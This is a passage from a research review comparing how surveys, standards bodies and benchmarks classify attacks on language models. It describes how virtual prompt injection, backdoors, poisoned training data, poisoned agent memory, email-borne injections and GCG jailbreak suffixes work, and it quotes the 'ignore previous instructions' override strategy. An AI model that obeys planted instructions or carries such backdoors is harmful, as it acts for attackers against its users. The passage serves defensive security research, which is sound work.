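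Zhou and colleagues put these attacks in an "inference phase", which covers attackers who can't change the model or its training data. But they describe LLM backdoors in general as "training-time white-box integrity attacks", where "white-box" means the attacker has access to the model's internals or training data. That description doesn't fit an attack made only through the prompt of a finished model, which happens after training and doesn't need such access.

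Zhou and colleagues also list greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) as a pre-training backdoor. GCG searches for a string of characters that gets a safety-trained model to comply when someone adds it to a request. The search needs a model that has already been trained, and it doesn't change that model. GCG would be a jailbreak under most of the definitions in the previous section. Zhou and colleagues discuss it under "gradient-based trigger optimization", so they probably included it because its search resembles the way attackers choose backdoor triggers.

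Backdoors can also be planted in an agent's memory. In *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe AgentPoison, which adds records that the agent retrieves when a trigger appears. They call the result an "embedding-space backdoor" because the agent searches its records using embeddings, which are numerical representations.

| Survey | Date | Relation between backdoors and poisoning | Attacks that leave the weights alone |
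|---|---|---|---|
| Shayegani and colleagues | 2023 | Not ranked | Neither word; poisoning belongs to training |
| Zhou and colleagues | February 2025 | Poisoning is the usual way to plant a backdoor | Can be backdoors |
| Xu and Parhi | May 2025 | Backdoors are a type of data poisoning | Can be backdoors or poisoning |
| Fendley and colleagues | June 2025 | One poisoning class, with or without a trigger | Excluded |
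| Chen and colleagues | August 2025 | Backdoor samples are one method of poisoning | Outside the definition, but the text mentions poisoned knowledge bases |
| Chu | April 2026 | Not ranked; sorted by layer | Can be poisoning |
| Lin and colleagues | April 2026 | Not ranked | Can be backdoors or poisoning |
| Natanzi and Tang | June 2026 | Backdoors are a special case of poisoning | Can be poisoning |

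Four of the eight surveys classify backdoors as a type of poisoning, and one gives backdoors priority. Six use "poisoning", "backdoor" or both for attacks that don't change the model's weights.

### Injections and jailbreaks planted in training

In 2023, researchers introduced an attack on training called *virtual prompt injection*. As Shayegani and colleagues describe it, the attacker collects questions on a topic and adds an instruction to each, for example to treat a certain newspaper as unreliable. Another model answers these longer questions. The attacker then deletes the instruction, pairs the original questions with the slanted answers, and slips the pairs into a dataset used to train models to follow instructions.

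Chen and colleagues write the intended effect as

M(x) = M(x ⊕ p) if x is on the chosen topic

where M is the trained model, x the user's request and p the deleted instruction, with ⊕ joining texts as before. On other topics the model behaves normally. In one test, the attackers poisoned 0.1% of a dataset, about 52 examples, and the share of negative answers about a politician rose from 0% to 40%.

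The classification depends on the author:

| Work | Where it puts virtual prompt injection |
|---|---|
| Shayegani and colleagues | Prompt injection |
| Chen and colleagues | Prompt injection, though they say the model has a "backdoor" |
| Xu and Parhi | Backdoor and data poisoning attacks |
| Zhou and colleagues | Backdoors planted in fine-tuning |
| Fendley and colleagues | Poisoning |
| *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on LLMs* | Data poisoning, as a type of backdoor attack |

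Shayegani and colleagues have a reason for their choice, because an indirect injection hidden in a web page could turn a model against the same newspaper, so the two attacks have the same effect. But the user of the poisoned model types an ordinary question, with no web page or email involved, so a detector that screens the input would find nothing malicious. Xu and Parhi report that filtering low-quality examples out of the training data, a defense against poisoning, works against this attack.

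Training attacks can also produce jailbreaks. Natanzi and Tang describe attackers who poison safety examples or weaken refusals during fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues include a "universal jailbreak backdoor", planted through the human feedback used in safety training. They also describe an attack on federated learning, in which several participants train copies of a model and combine the results. If one participant trains on unsafe answers, the combined model becomes less safe for everyone.

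Under *Jailbroken*'s definition, a jailbreak needs a modified prompt. A backdoor's trigger counts as that modification, but the federated attack needs no trigger. If training has removed the refusal altogether, a user can make the request without modifying it. This achieves what a jailbreaker wants, but it isn't a jailbreak by that definition.

### Four properties behind the words

The terms "poisoning", "backdoor" and "prompt attack" combine four properties: when the attacker acts, what the attack changes, whether it needs a trigger, and how long the effect lasts. The table describes cases C to F by these properties. The last column lists the names used in the papers for attacks of the same kind.

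| Case | When the attacker acts | What changes | Trigger | How long it lasts | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: email asks for a file | During use | The current input | None | One task | Indirect prompt injection (Natanzi and Tang, Chu) |
| D: email makes the assistant save a rule | During use | Stored data: a note | None, but the agent must load the note | Until someone removes the note | Memory poisoning (Lin and colleagues, Chu); prompt injection through stored memory (Natanzi and Tang) |
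| E: planted document steers one answer | During use, before the question | Stored data: a document | The chosen question | While the document stays in the store | Backdoor or data poisoning (Xu and Parhi); retrieval poisoning (Natanzi and Tang) |
| F: planted training examples | Before release | The weights | The chosen phrase | Until further training removes it, if it does | Backdoor (Zhou and colleagues); data poisoning (Chen and colleagues); both (Xu and Parhi, Natanzi and Tang) |

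Authors who call D, E and F poisoning do so because the attack makes a change that outlasts the attacker's involvement. Those who call E and F backdoors do so because of the trigger. C and D are injections because the email contains an instruction for the assistant. Containing an instruction is not one of the four properties, and a false document in E can work without an instruction.

Chu uses one of these properties, the gap between planting an attack and its effect, as a classification axis with four classes. In the first three, the effect comes in the same call to the model, later in the same session, or in a later session through saved memory. In the fourth, sessions don't limit the gap, as when a payload sits in the weights until a trigger appears. C belongs to the first class, D to the third and F to the fourth. E is harder to place because an outsider can add a document to the store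 without any session taking place.

The term *persistent* also has two meanings. Fendley and colleagues call an attack persistent if it still works after further training or a defense. Lin and colleagues use persistence to mean that an agent can recall a poisoned entry in later sessions. The note in D is persistent in the second sense even if one deletion would remove it.

### Agent memory blurs the line between training and use

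The best argument for strictly separating attacks made during training from attacks made during use is practical. Chu points out that an attack stored in memory leaves entries that someone can audit, while an attack stored in the weights does not. On this view, D is a delayed prompt injection, because the model reads the note as text and the effect ends when someone deletes the note.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that memory poisoning is fundamentally different from injection, because an injection has to be in the model's context every time it acts, whereas memory poisoning needs only one successful write. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, running the same model. Attacks wrote a malicious entry to memory in 34.25% of cases on OpenClaw and 66.67% on Hermes. Of those entries, 17.40% on OpenClaw and 64.70% on Hermes affected a later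 session.

The design of Hermes weakens the distinction between poisoning and attacks made through the prompt. Hermes copies its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, so any attacker's text saved there is in the context every time. Text from an email, which should have no authority, then appears in the part of the context that is supposed to take priority over the user's instructions.

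Their better argument is that some attacks contain no instruction. A document might state a false company procedure as fact, which the agent then saves because it looks useful. The best of four injection detectors caught 84.44% of memory attacks with recognizable patterns, such as explicit commands, but only 42.50% of those without. Planted false facts got into memory and then affected a later session in about 27% of attempts on Hermes and 0.5% on OpenClaw (the product of the two reported rates). Memory poisoning therefore seems to include both delayed injections, like D, and false information, like E.

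Some kinds of memory also resemble training. Hermes can turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, or "skill", and revise it after each use. Dash and colleagues warn that Hermes treats every step that ran without an error as validated, so later revisions build on a planted step. In a related experiment on skills that an agent derives from earlier ones, Lin and colleagues found that removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing every skill derived from them recovered more, but not all of it. Deleting the note therefore does not end the attack here, even though the weights never changed.

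Memory isn't always human-readable. Lin and colleagues describe MemT-1.0, which stores memories by updating a matrix of numbers while its learned weights stay fixed. An attack on that matrix would leave the weights unchanged, but an auditor couldn't find it by reading the entries.

Some backdoor attacks are also hard to classify because they happen during training but work through the model's input. In *prompt tuning*, developers train a set of numbers that goes into the model along with the user's text, and leave the model's own parameters fixed. Zhou and colleagues include attacks that plant a backdoor in these numbers.

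So it is usually clear whether an attack changed the weights, but knowing this doesn't tell us when the attacker acted, whether anyone can inspect the damage, or whether deleting the planted item will undo it. The answer can also change over time. Natanzi and Tang warn that text written by models can return to training data and bring traces of an attack with it. If a developer later trains a model on an assistant's saved sessions, the hotel rule from case D could end up in the weights.

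## Do NIST, OWASP, MITRE and MLCommons agree on the terms?

Four organizations that publish standards have schemes that cover attacks on LLMs: NIST; OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security; MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogs how attackers operate; and MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks. They agree on terms more than the surveys do, though mostly in the easy cases.

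### Four documents with different jobs

The NIST taxonomy is voluntary and is meant to give later standards a common language. The current edition, from March 2025, sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its lifecycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The abstract of the 2023 edition names nearly the same properties. The 2025 edition has an index that gives each attack an ID, such as NISTAML.018 for prompt injection. The IDs make attacks easier to cite, although NIST reported in June 2025 that the page where the index starts contains an error.

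OWASP's list of the top ten risks for LLM applications is for people who have to decide what to fix first. For the current edition, published in August 2026, OWASP (2026) drew on hundreds of security experts and thousands of real incidents. The incident data is new, but Invicti (2026), a security company, points out that the list is still based mainly on a community vote. Prompt injection ranked first again despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

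OWASP's ten entries are different kinds of things. Prompt injection is a method, misinformation is a result, "excessive agency" is a design fault (giving a model more power to act than it should have), and "vector and embedding weaknesses" concern one component, the searchable store. That's reasonable for a priority list, but it means one attack can belong under several entries.

OWASP's numbering also changes between editions. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* counts eight entries that moved. LLM04 was data and model poisoning in the 2025 list, but SC Media's version of the 2026 list puts supply chain risks fourth and poisoning fifth, so "LLM04" is ambiguous when a paper cites it without a year.

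OWASP has a separate top ten for agents. According to a summary held by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center, the list is labeled 2026 but dates from December 2025, and its first entry is agent goal hijacking. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the LLM list is enough for a system that only generates text and that both lists apply once the system can call a tool. The attack on the assistant in case C is therefore prompt injection on the LLM list and agent goal hijacking on the agent list.

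MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), now in version 2026.07, catalogs attacker techniques. Its top level has 16 tactics, each an attacker's immediate goal, such as getting in (Initial Access), staying in (Persistence) or getting data out (Exfiltration). The techniques are listed below the tactics, each with a maturity rating of feasible, demonstrated or realized. An analyst can describe an incident as a series of steps, so it is normal for one attack to have several entries.

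The MLCommons taxonomy exists to build a benchmark. In version 0.7, published in February 2026 as *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) sort jailbreak prompts by mechanism, meaning how the wording manipulates the model. They describe four broad groups:

- prompts that override the rules or assign the model a persona
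- rewordings that keep the meaning of a harmful request
- encodings and unusual formats
- arrangements of instructions, such as a harmless scene built around a harmful core

In version 0.7, every test prompt must go in exactly one category at the lowest level. Version 0.5 grouped prompts under looser descriptive labels, which made it hard to say what kind of manipulation a model had resisted. MLCommons also has a hazard taxonomy, which sorts harmful outputs by subject and is used in its safety benchmark AILuminate. Maple and colleagues treat the attack and hazard taxonomies as independent, since one attack can elicit many kinds of harm. Version 0.7 contains no model scores because the team had not yet measured how reliably its automated judges grade each type of attack.

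### Jailbreaking as a kind of injection

Three of the four bodies place jailbreaking inside a broader class of attacks made through the prompt. Vassilev and colleagues call it a specific kind of "direct prompting attack". The 2025 OWASP list, in CIRCL's summary, treats it as the subset of prompt injection in which the model "disregards its safety protocols entirely". Maple and colleagues define a jailbreak as "a special case of prompt injection" that aims to evade safety policy. This is close to Li and Fung's position and conflicts with that of Damianakis and Psounis.

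NIST uses its terms less consistently than the diagram suggests. The chapter on attacks typed by the user is titled "Direct Prompting Attacks", but the index instead lists "prompt injection", next to "indirect prompt injection". Elsewhere, NIST describes a prompt injection as something that overrides instructions placed in the context, such as a system prompt. By that description, case A on a chatbot without a system prompt would be a direct prompting attack and a jailbreak, but not an injection.

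MITRE has separate entries for prompt injection and jailbreaking, but they overlap heavily. It defines a prompt injection as a malicious prompt that makes a model "act in unintended ways", and direct injection explicitly includes getting the model to produce harmful content. A jailbreak makes the model bypass its safety behavior or guardrails to produce "outputs the model is intended to withhold". The first jailbreak strategy MITRE lists is telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, which is how Goodside's original injection examples worked.

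Under MITRE's definition, a jailbreak can happen without a prompt, for example when someone downloads an open model and fine-tunes it until it stops refusing. NIST calls this "fine-tuning circumvention" and files it under a different capability, control of the model. MLCommons leaves out attacks on training.

The bodies also differ on who can deliver a jailbreak. MLCommons requires the user to write it, and NIST classifies it as a direct attack. A planted document that gets a model to produce forbidden content, like the knowledge-base attack that Xia and colleagues reviewed, is not a jailbreak under either scheme. MITRE's definition doesn't specify who supplies the text, so under it the same attack can be both an indirect injection and a jailbreak.

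### Poisoning and backdoors

NIST, OWASP and MITRE all have an entry for poisoning, with the same core meaning as in the surveys. NIST ties *data poisoning* to control of training data and *model poisoning* to control of the model. It calls attacks like case F "backdoor poisoning", a name that makes a backdoor a kind of poisoning. The documents differ on how much the word covers beyond training.

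MITRE uses "poisoning" most broadly. Its "RAG poisoning" means placing false information or an injected instruction in a store that an application searches. It also calls an agent tool "poisoned" if an attacker has tampered with the tool's description, responses or code. NIST classifies control over documents that a model reads at runtime as indirect prompt injection. The two organizations therefore classify a planted document differently, even though both describe the same attacker access.

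MITRE's entries use "backdoor" mainly for an effect that attackers can achieve in several ways, such as poisoning the training data or changing the model's architecture. A model's file can also include a template that assembles the model's input. In July 2026 MITRE added a technique in which the attacker alters this template, without changing the weights, so that it can add hidden instructions each time someone uses the model. MITRE calls this "covert instruction injection" but files it under manipulation of the model, whereas the surveys by Xu and Parhi and by Zhou and colleagues would probably classify it as a backdoor.

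### The six cases under the four schemes

The bodies don't classify the six test cases themselves, so the categories in the table are inferred from each body's definitions and, for some OWASP entries, from the title alone. "Two" or "three" means the case fits that many categories.

| Case | NIST | OWASP, LLM list | MITRE | MLCommons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: play scene, plain chatbot | Jailbreak, a direct prompting attack | Prompt injection | Two: direct injection, jailbreak | Jailbreak |
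| B: forbidden discount | Direct prompting attack, with two possible goals | Prompt injection | Direct injection; also a jailbreak if the shop's rule is a guardrail | No place |
| C: email asks for a file | Indirect injection | Three: prompt injection, information disclosure, excessive agency | Two: indirect injection, tool invocation | No place |
| D: email plants a lasting rule | Indirect injection; the index has no entry for memory | Prompt injection | Indirect injection, with persistence as the purpose | No place |
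| E: planted document steers an answer | Indirect injection, even without an instruction | Two: vector and embedding weaknesses, data and model poisoning | RAG poisoning; also injection if the document gives instructions | No place |
| F: planted training examples | Two: data poisoning, backdoor poisoning | Data and model poisoning | Two: training data poisoning, model poisoning | No place |

MLCommons does not cover five of the six. Maple and colleagues exclude indirect injection, attacks on training and conversations of more than one turn so that a score reflects only resistance to a single hostile prompt. B involves a user who may need only one message, but it is left out because the benchmark starts from requests that are safety hazards, and a request for a discount is not one.

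B is also hard to classify with NIST's terms, because it fits two of the goals in NIST's taxonomy. One is an *integrity violation*, which makes a system work against its intended objectives, as the assistant does when it promises a discount. The other is *misuse enablement*, which means getting around restrictions set by the system's owner, and NIST counts system prompts among those restrictions.

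Case C has three OWASP entries because each describes a different part of the same event. The attack began with prompt injection and led to disclosure, and excessive agency allowed the assistant to send the file. If someone records a case like C only as a leak, it won't add to the count for prompt injection, which may partly explain the low number of recorded injections. ATLAS also has several entries for one attack, so anyone who treats each entry as a separate attack will count too many.

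D is now easier to classify. According to Invicti, the 2026 edition widened OWASP's prompt injection entry to cover memory persistence and attacks that cross between text and other media. That puts memory attacks under injection, contrary to the view that Dash and colleagues defend. Besides direct and indirect injection, MITRE has a third type called "triggered", in which a user's action or an event sets off a prompt that may already be in the victim's system. Loading a saved note might count as such an event. But an attack can be both indirect and triggered, because "triggered" describes when an injection acts, while the other two terms describe how it arrives.

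### What the schemes share

Damianakis and Psounis write that NIST, MITRE and OWASP "share little beyond the direct/indirect split". That is roughly right for attacks made through the prompt, but it understates their overall agreement, since all three also recognize poisoning of training data and would put case F there. The split itself is also less uniform than the quotation suggests. NIST uses more than one name for the direct half, MITRE has its third type, and MLCommons uses the split only to mark what its benchmark leaves out.

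The organizations do link their documents. OWASP's 2026 list maps to NIST, ATLAS, CWE (a catalog of software weaknesses) and OWASP's own list for agents. OWASP has also released a crosswalk to other security and compliance frameworks. These links help a company that has to report under several schemes, but they can't make the categories equivalent. For example, a link from OWASP's prompt injection entry to MITRE's jailbreak entry would connect a class of hostile inputs to one that includes edited model weights.

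### Whether other authors adopt the standards

Many authors borrow the top level of an existing standard and write their own categories underneath. CrowdStrike, a security company, promotes its *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods* as a guide to OWASP's number one risk. It keeps the split between direct and indirect injection but lists more than 185 of its own named techniques under it. Cisco's *AI Security and Safety Taxonomy* includes classifications from existing standards, yet Cisco presents it as the first to combine security risks with safety risks. HiddenLayer, another security company, calls its own taxonomy "yet another standard".

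Academic authors usually object that the standards are too coarse. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues argue in *Guarding the Guardrails* that existing taxonomies either miss part of the range of attacks or emphasize categories of risk over jailbreaking techniques. Maple and colleagues make the same complaint about OWASP and NIST. If a role-play prompt and an encoded prompt are both labeled "policy evasion", a tester can't tell which one got past the defense. This is a fair reason not to build a benchmark from OWASP's list, which OWASP didn't design for that, but a weaker reason to redefine "jailbreak" or "injection", because an author could add techniques under NIST's definitions without changing the definitions themselves.

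These examples probably understate how often people adopt the standards. Authors who are content with OWASP's categories use them and have no reason to publish their own, so a search for taxonomies mostly finds authors who are dissatisfied with the standards. Datasets are a somewhat fairer test, since their creators need labels whether or not they care about taxonomy. Damianakis and Psounis surveyed more than 20 public prompt injection datasets and found none that used a standardized set of attack categories. Some label each text only as an attack or not, and others describe the technique in their creators' own words.

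## Why do the taxonomies disagree?

Much of the disagreement arises because authors sort attacks by different properties but use the same few words for the resulting categories. The most detailed evidence comes from Damianakis and Psounis, who compared 44 taxonomies, standards and label sets for prompt injection and jailbreaking, dated from 2022 to September 2026. Of the 1,488 categories they extracted, 779 describe, at least in part, how an attack's text is built. The other 709 describe something else, such as what the attacker wants or how the text reaches the model.

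In the crosswalk's entries for NIST, MITRE and OWASP, "injection" and "jailbreak" are both in the second group, but they describe different properties of an attack. Direct and indirect injection are delivery channels, while jailbreaking is mainly a goal, so one attack can be both. Damianakis and Psounis themselves define injection by a third property, how the attack works.

### How the crosswalk was coded

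The crosswalk uses the six classes of PIAtlas. Each class covers one part of the text that an attacker can change while making the same request:

- the instruction itself, as when it cancels earlier instructions
- its apparent source, as when it imitates a system message
- its legibility, as when it is encoded or translated
- the reason to comply, such as a claim of urgency
- the situation, such as a role or a fictional world
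- the form of the response, as when the text forbids a refusal

Damianakis and Psounis matched each category in other schemes to a class in their own, or marked it as lying on another axis. They wrote "or" where the matching class depends on the individual attack, "+" where a category combines classes, and "partly outside" where a category also depends on another axis. They left out schemes that classify something other than attack text, such as the ways an agent can fail.

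None of the 1,488 categories needed a seventh class. Damianakis and Psounis call this evidence rather than proof, and it is fairly weak evidence, because a category that fits no class can go on another axis and some placements are only the "closest match" to a vague definition. They also wrote and validated the crosswalk themselves, so they were judging rival schemes by their own. Any author who did this would find gaps in the rivals. Chu, who sorts attacks by an agent's layers and by how long they take to act, could draw up a similar table in which PIAtlas covered neither. Damianakis and Psounis have released the crosswalk as data, so others can recode it.

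The split between 779 and 709 also depends on how finely each scheme divides its subject. The benchmark BIPIA lists ten kinds of spying code as separate attack goals, and all ten count toward the 709. A scheme of 40 persuasion techniques falls almost entirely within one PIAtlas class, the reason to comply. The totals therefore don't show how common each kind of attack is.

Including a category on another axis isn't a mistake either. Of the 29 schemes in the paper's main comparison, 25 include at least one other axis, but some keep the axes separate. CyberSecEval 2, for example, labels each test case with an injection method and, separately, a delivery type. The crosswalk is more convincing on how differently the schemes divide the same attacks. One scheme lists 29 techniques and another lists five, while a third puts most handwritten attacks under "manual template". Only 8 of the 29 schemes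 have a category for imitating a trusted source.

### What the schemes sort by

Seven axes account for most of the differences:

- *Goal* is what the attacker wants. Perez and Ribeiro separated goal hijacking from prompt leaking.
- *Channel* is how the attack reaches the model. Maloyan and Namiot's 2026 taxonomy of attacks on coding assistants separates the user's prompt from code repositories, documentation, web pages and tool connections.
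- *Access* is what the attacker can see or change. Hong and colleagues first divide jailbreaks into black-box attacks, which use only the model's inputs and outputs, and white-box attacks, which use its parameters or training process.
- *Search method* is how the attacker found the text. A 2026 survey by Wang, Li and colleagues separates handwritten templates from text generated by a language model or by an optimization program.
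- *Life stage* is when the attack happens. Xu and Parhi separate attacks on training from attacks on a finished model. Other authors mean the stage of the attack, as in the seven-stage "promptware kill chain" of Brodt and colleagues (2026), which runs from first entry to final damage.
- *Mechanism* is how the attack works. MLCommons looks for it in the wording of the prompt, while *Jailbroken* looks for it in the weakness of safety training that the prompt exploits.
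- *Impact* is what the victim loses. Rehberger's 2024 scheme uses the traditional security categories of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

The email in case C, which tells an assistant to forward a file, can be classified on all of these axes. The attacker wants to steal the file, delivers the attack by email, needs only black-box access and probably wrote the email by hand. The attack happens while the model is in use, relies on a plain instruction and breaches the victim's confidentiality. These descriptions are all true, so schemes that use different axes needn't contradict each other, but they do conflict when each is expected to give the attack its one correct name.

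The axis an author prefers depends on what the taxonomy is for. Chu wants to help agent designers decide where to put their defenses, and objects that sorting by attack type (jailbreaking, injection, poisoning) groups together attacks that need different defenses. A numerical attack on the model's input and a poisoned document that corrupts an agent's memory may both be called "adversarial inputs", but the first needs a fix in the model and the second in how the agent manages its memory. The objection is reasonable for a designer, but someone who tests whether a model resists role-play prompts would get little help from Chu's layers.

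### How mixed axes make categories overlap

When a scheme lists goals and techniques together as categories, every attack fits at least two of them, because every attack has both a goal and a technique. If the scheme uses only one axis, its author can define the categories so that each attack fits only one.

As Damianakis and Psounis describe it, the 2024 taxonomy by Rossi and colleagues first divides injections into direct and indirect. It then sorts direct injections into six classes by how the prompt is built, and indirect injections into four classes, mostly by how the prompt is delivered. An email that carries an encoded instruction is an indirect injection that also uses obfuscation, but the scheme allows only one category per attack and lists obfuscation only as a direct class. If the email is labeled indirect, the encoding is not recorded.

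A grid avoids this by crossing the axes, which gives m × n cells and puts each attack in one of them. Iyer and colleagues built a grid of four targets and six techniques, with 24 cells. But the six technique columns describe different properties. Three are about wording, one is about the medium (such as an image), one is about the channel and one is about the model's internals. An encoded instruction on a web page therefore fits two columns. Iyer and colleagues try to settle such cases by which defense the attack gets past, but that doesn't work if it gets past two.

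### GCG is several things at once

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zhou and colleagues list among backdoors, shows how far the labels can diverge. In this attack, a program searches for a string to add to the end of a request. It uses the model's gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would affect the output, and repeatedly replaces parts of the string until the model is likely to begin its answer by agreeing. Finding the string, which looks like gibberish, requires access to a model's parameters, but anyone can paste it into a chat afterward.

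| Scheme | Where GCG belongs | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Iyer and colleagues, tree | Attack generation | How the attacker found the text |
| Iyer and colleagues, grid | Obfuscation that bypasses safety training | The defense it gets past, and its goal |
| Xu, Hu and colleagues | Jailbreak based on the model's output probabilities | How the attacker found the text, and with what access |
| Rossi and colleagues | Adversarial suffix, a kind of direct injection | Channel, then technique |
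| Damianakis and Psounis | Obfuscation, if there are trusted instructions to override | How the text looks |
| Zhou and colleagues | Backdoor | Resemblance to the search for a backdoor trigger |

GCG is a search method, the text it produces is classed as obfuscation, and it is usually used to jailbreak a model. All three descriptions can be correct. The backdoor label is harder to defend, because the attacker plants nothing in the model.

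"Obfuscation" is an odd word for a GCG suffix, because the harmful request stays in plain language in front of it and nothing is hidden from a reader. Damianakis and Psounis put meaningless strings in the obfuscation class because of their form. Yet they also write that GCG searches for a string that forces the model to open its response agreeably, which fits their class for the form of the response. Even a taxonomy with a single axis needs a rule for attacks that fit two of its classes.

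Iyer and colleagues treat "GCG" and "adversarial suffix" as separate attacks, which distinguishes the method (GCG) from its product (the suffix). They say this prevents double-counting, but a paper that describes one attack by both terms adds two mentions to their total.

### Twenty-nine names for one attack

Authors also use different names for the same attack. Iyer and colleagues found GCG under 29 names in 376 papers, and AutoDAN, a program that generates jailbreak prompts, under 11 names in 259 papers. Some of these names may differ only in spelling or abbreviation, which would make papers harder to search for but wouldn't confuse readers.

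The 932 papers came from a database run by Promptfoo, which doesn't publish its rules for including papers. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extracted the named attacks on finished models from each paper, leaving out attacks on training. This produced 6,366 mentions from 863 of the papers. Iyer and colleagues then merged different names for the same attack, using more than 50 hand-made groups of variants, which left 2,521 distinct "attack groups".

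The 60.4% reduction from mentions to groups does not measure confused naming, because ten papers that all write "GCG" produce ten mentions and one group. The manual review of attacks that papers presented as new gives more direct evidence of harm. It corrected 33 claims of novelty, including five uncredited rediscoveries of earlier attacks and four cases in which different attacks shared a name. Most of the rest were general terms or duplicates that the model had wrongly marked as new.

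To place the attack groups in the taxonomy, the pipeline first looked for an exact match with a category name (2.1% of cases), then for a similar spelling (2.7%). For the remaining 95.2%, Gemini chose a category from a catalog. Iyer and colleagues checked several of these steps by hand:

| What they checked | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Were the extracted attacks real? | 76 attacks from 13 papers | All 76 were |
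| Did the model miss any? | 85 attacks in the same papers | It missed 9 |
| Did Gemini choose the right category? | 200 attack groups | 92.0% correct |
| Did the record credit the right source? | 100 attributions | 72 correct, 14 unclear, 14 wrong |

The missed attacks were all lesser-known ones, including the planted-document attack PoisonedRAG. The model sometimes missed them in the same paragraph where it identified GCG, though the paper described both in equal detail. The pipeline therefore probably overstates how much of the literature concerns famous attacks. Of the 16 classification errors, 12 were in the right branch of the tree, so they barely affect broad totals. But accuracy fell to 73.3% for attacks that extract information, in a sample of only 15.

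The taxonomy also has the opposite problem, where one name covers many attacks. Sixty of its end points each hold ten or more techniques. The end point for GCG holds 67 attack groups, and the one for altered images holds 126.

### Totals depend on where the line is

Iyer and colleagues count 2,869 mentions of jailbreaking and 472 of prompt injection, a ratio of about six to one. Much of this gap may come from how they define prompt injection rather than from what researchers study, because they reserve the term for attacks delivered through outside content. They classify direct injection either under jailbreaking, as "instruction hijacking", or under information disclosure.

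The paper may also count some indirect injection as jailbreaking. It cites InjecAgent, a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, for the jailbreaking group that covers abuse of an agent's tools.

The paper gives mentions only for whole categories, so this rough recalculation uses end points instead. Jailbreaking has 316 end points and prompt injection has 47, a ratio of 6.7 to one. Moving instruction hijacking (27) and the group for agents (36) from jailbreaking to prompt injection gives 253 and 110, or 2.3 to one. The new ratio is only a rough estimate, since some of the 63 end points moved may not be injections and other injections may remain under jailbreaking. Still, it shows that a defensible change of definition can cut the ratio by more than half.

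Other definitions would change the totals even more, even with the same papers and attacks. Li and Fung count every attack made through the prompt as injection, so injection would have around 3,300 mentions, with jailbreaking as a subset. Hong and colleagues treat injection as a type of jailbreaking, which would give jailbreaking roughly the same total.

Comparisons within a single scheme are safer. Iyer and colleagues report that attacks on safety training fell from 92% of attack groups in late 2023 to 74% in early 2026, while attacks that hijack systems and tools rose from 5% to 16%. The exact shares depend on their rule for separating harmful output from harmful action, but they applied the same rule throughout. The first period has only 42 papers, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than its size.

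### When the disagreement does harm

Some disagreements are harmless because a reader can translate between the terms. Giarrusso and colleagues call one family of jailbreaks "data poisoning attacks". In Damianakis and Psounis's summary, this family covers false facts, worked examples and gradual escalation placed in a conversation, and doesn't involve training data. The name conflicts with nearly every definition of poisoning in the surveys above, but anyone who reads the description can classify these attacks under another heading.

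Translation may also work in only one direction. If every category in a detailed scheme fits inside one category of a broader scheme, the detailed labels are easy to convert to broad ones, but they can't be recovered from the broad labels alone. An attack that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, labels "prompt engineering" could belong to any of five of the six PIAtlas classes, and the label isn't enough to determine which.

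Keeping the original text of attacks solves part of the problem, because researchers can use it to relabel them. Damianakis and Psounis combined 20 public datasets, eight of which don't label techniques, and assigned new labels to 8,663 of the attacks by reading their text. But the text doesn't always show who supplied it, how it reached the model, or whether the application had instructions for it to override. For example, someone could send the same role-play prompt to a plain chatbot or to a shop's assistant. Under Damianakis and Psounis's definition, it can be an injection only when sent to the shop's assistant, which has application instructions to override.

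This kind of disagreement is harmful because nobody recorded the facts needed to translate between the taxonomies. Hong and colleagues complain that public collections rarely record what the attacker could do, how much the attacker had to know about the system prompt, or what resources the attack required. Their own collection, JailbreakDB, improves on this by storing a system prompt with each of its 445,752 jailbreak prompts, so a reader can look there for instructions the attack would have to override. But its labels cover only whether the text is a jailbreak, where it came from and what tactic it uses, not what access the attacker had.

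The records that Iyer and colleagues released have a similar limit. A researcher could use them to reclassify instruction hijacking as injection and redo the counts, but not to separate role-play attacks on plain chatbots from those on applications with their own rules. The researcher would need to check the original papers for that, and they may not describe the setup.

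## What do the benchmarks test, and what do they leave out?

A benchmark's designers choose which attacks to include, and their selection rule in effect defines the attack category, even if they never write a definition. A score for resistance to "jailbreaks" or "prompt injection" therefore applies only to attacks that fit the rule. Six well-known benchmarks use quite different rules, and none has an obvious place for case B, in which a customer talks a shop's assistant into a forbidden discount.

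### What counts as an attack

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench* from a list of 510 harmful behaviors, which they wrote by hand using GPT-4's summary of four AI companies' usage policies as a guide. A test case is an input meant to produce one of these behaviors. The attack success rate is the share of test cases for which a classifier finds the behavior in the model's reply.

This rule defines success by the attacker's goal alone. It is broader than the definition in *Jailbroken*, which requires a modified prompt and a model trained to refuse the original one. One of HarmBench's attack methods is asking for the harmful behavior directly, which counts as a success if the model complies. A practical advantage of the rule is that the list of behaviors stays the same when a developer changes what a model refuses.

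A hundred of the behaviors come with a supporting text, such as a profile of a person the model is asked to mislead. These behaviors don't test injection, even though the model reads a text as well as a request, because the harmful request comes from the user and the text is only background.

JailbreakBench has the same kind of rule and a shorter list. According to Iyer and colleagues, it has 100 behaviors, and its attacks include GCG and PAIR. PAIR uses one language model to write and refine prompts against another.

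InjecAgent and AgentDojo define an attack mainly by the channel it arrives through. InjecAgent combines 17 user tasks with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. The instructions are placed in tool output, and 30 are meant to cause a harmful action while 32 are meant to steal data. AgentDojo plants an attacker's task in the data an agent reads while doing office work, banking, travel booking or Slack messaging for a user.

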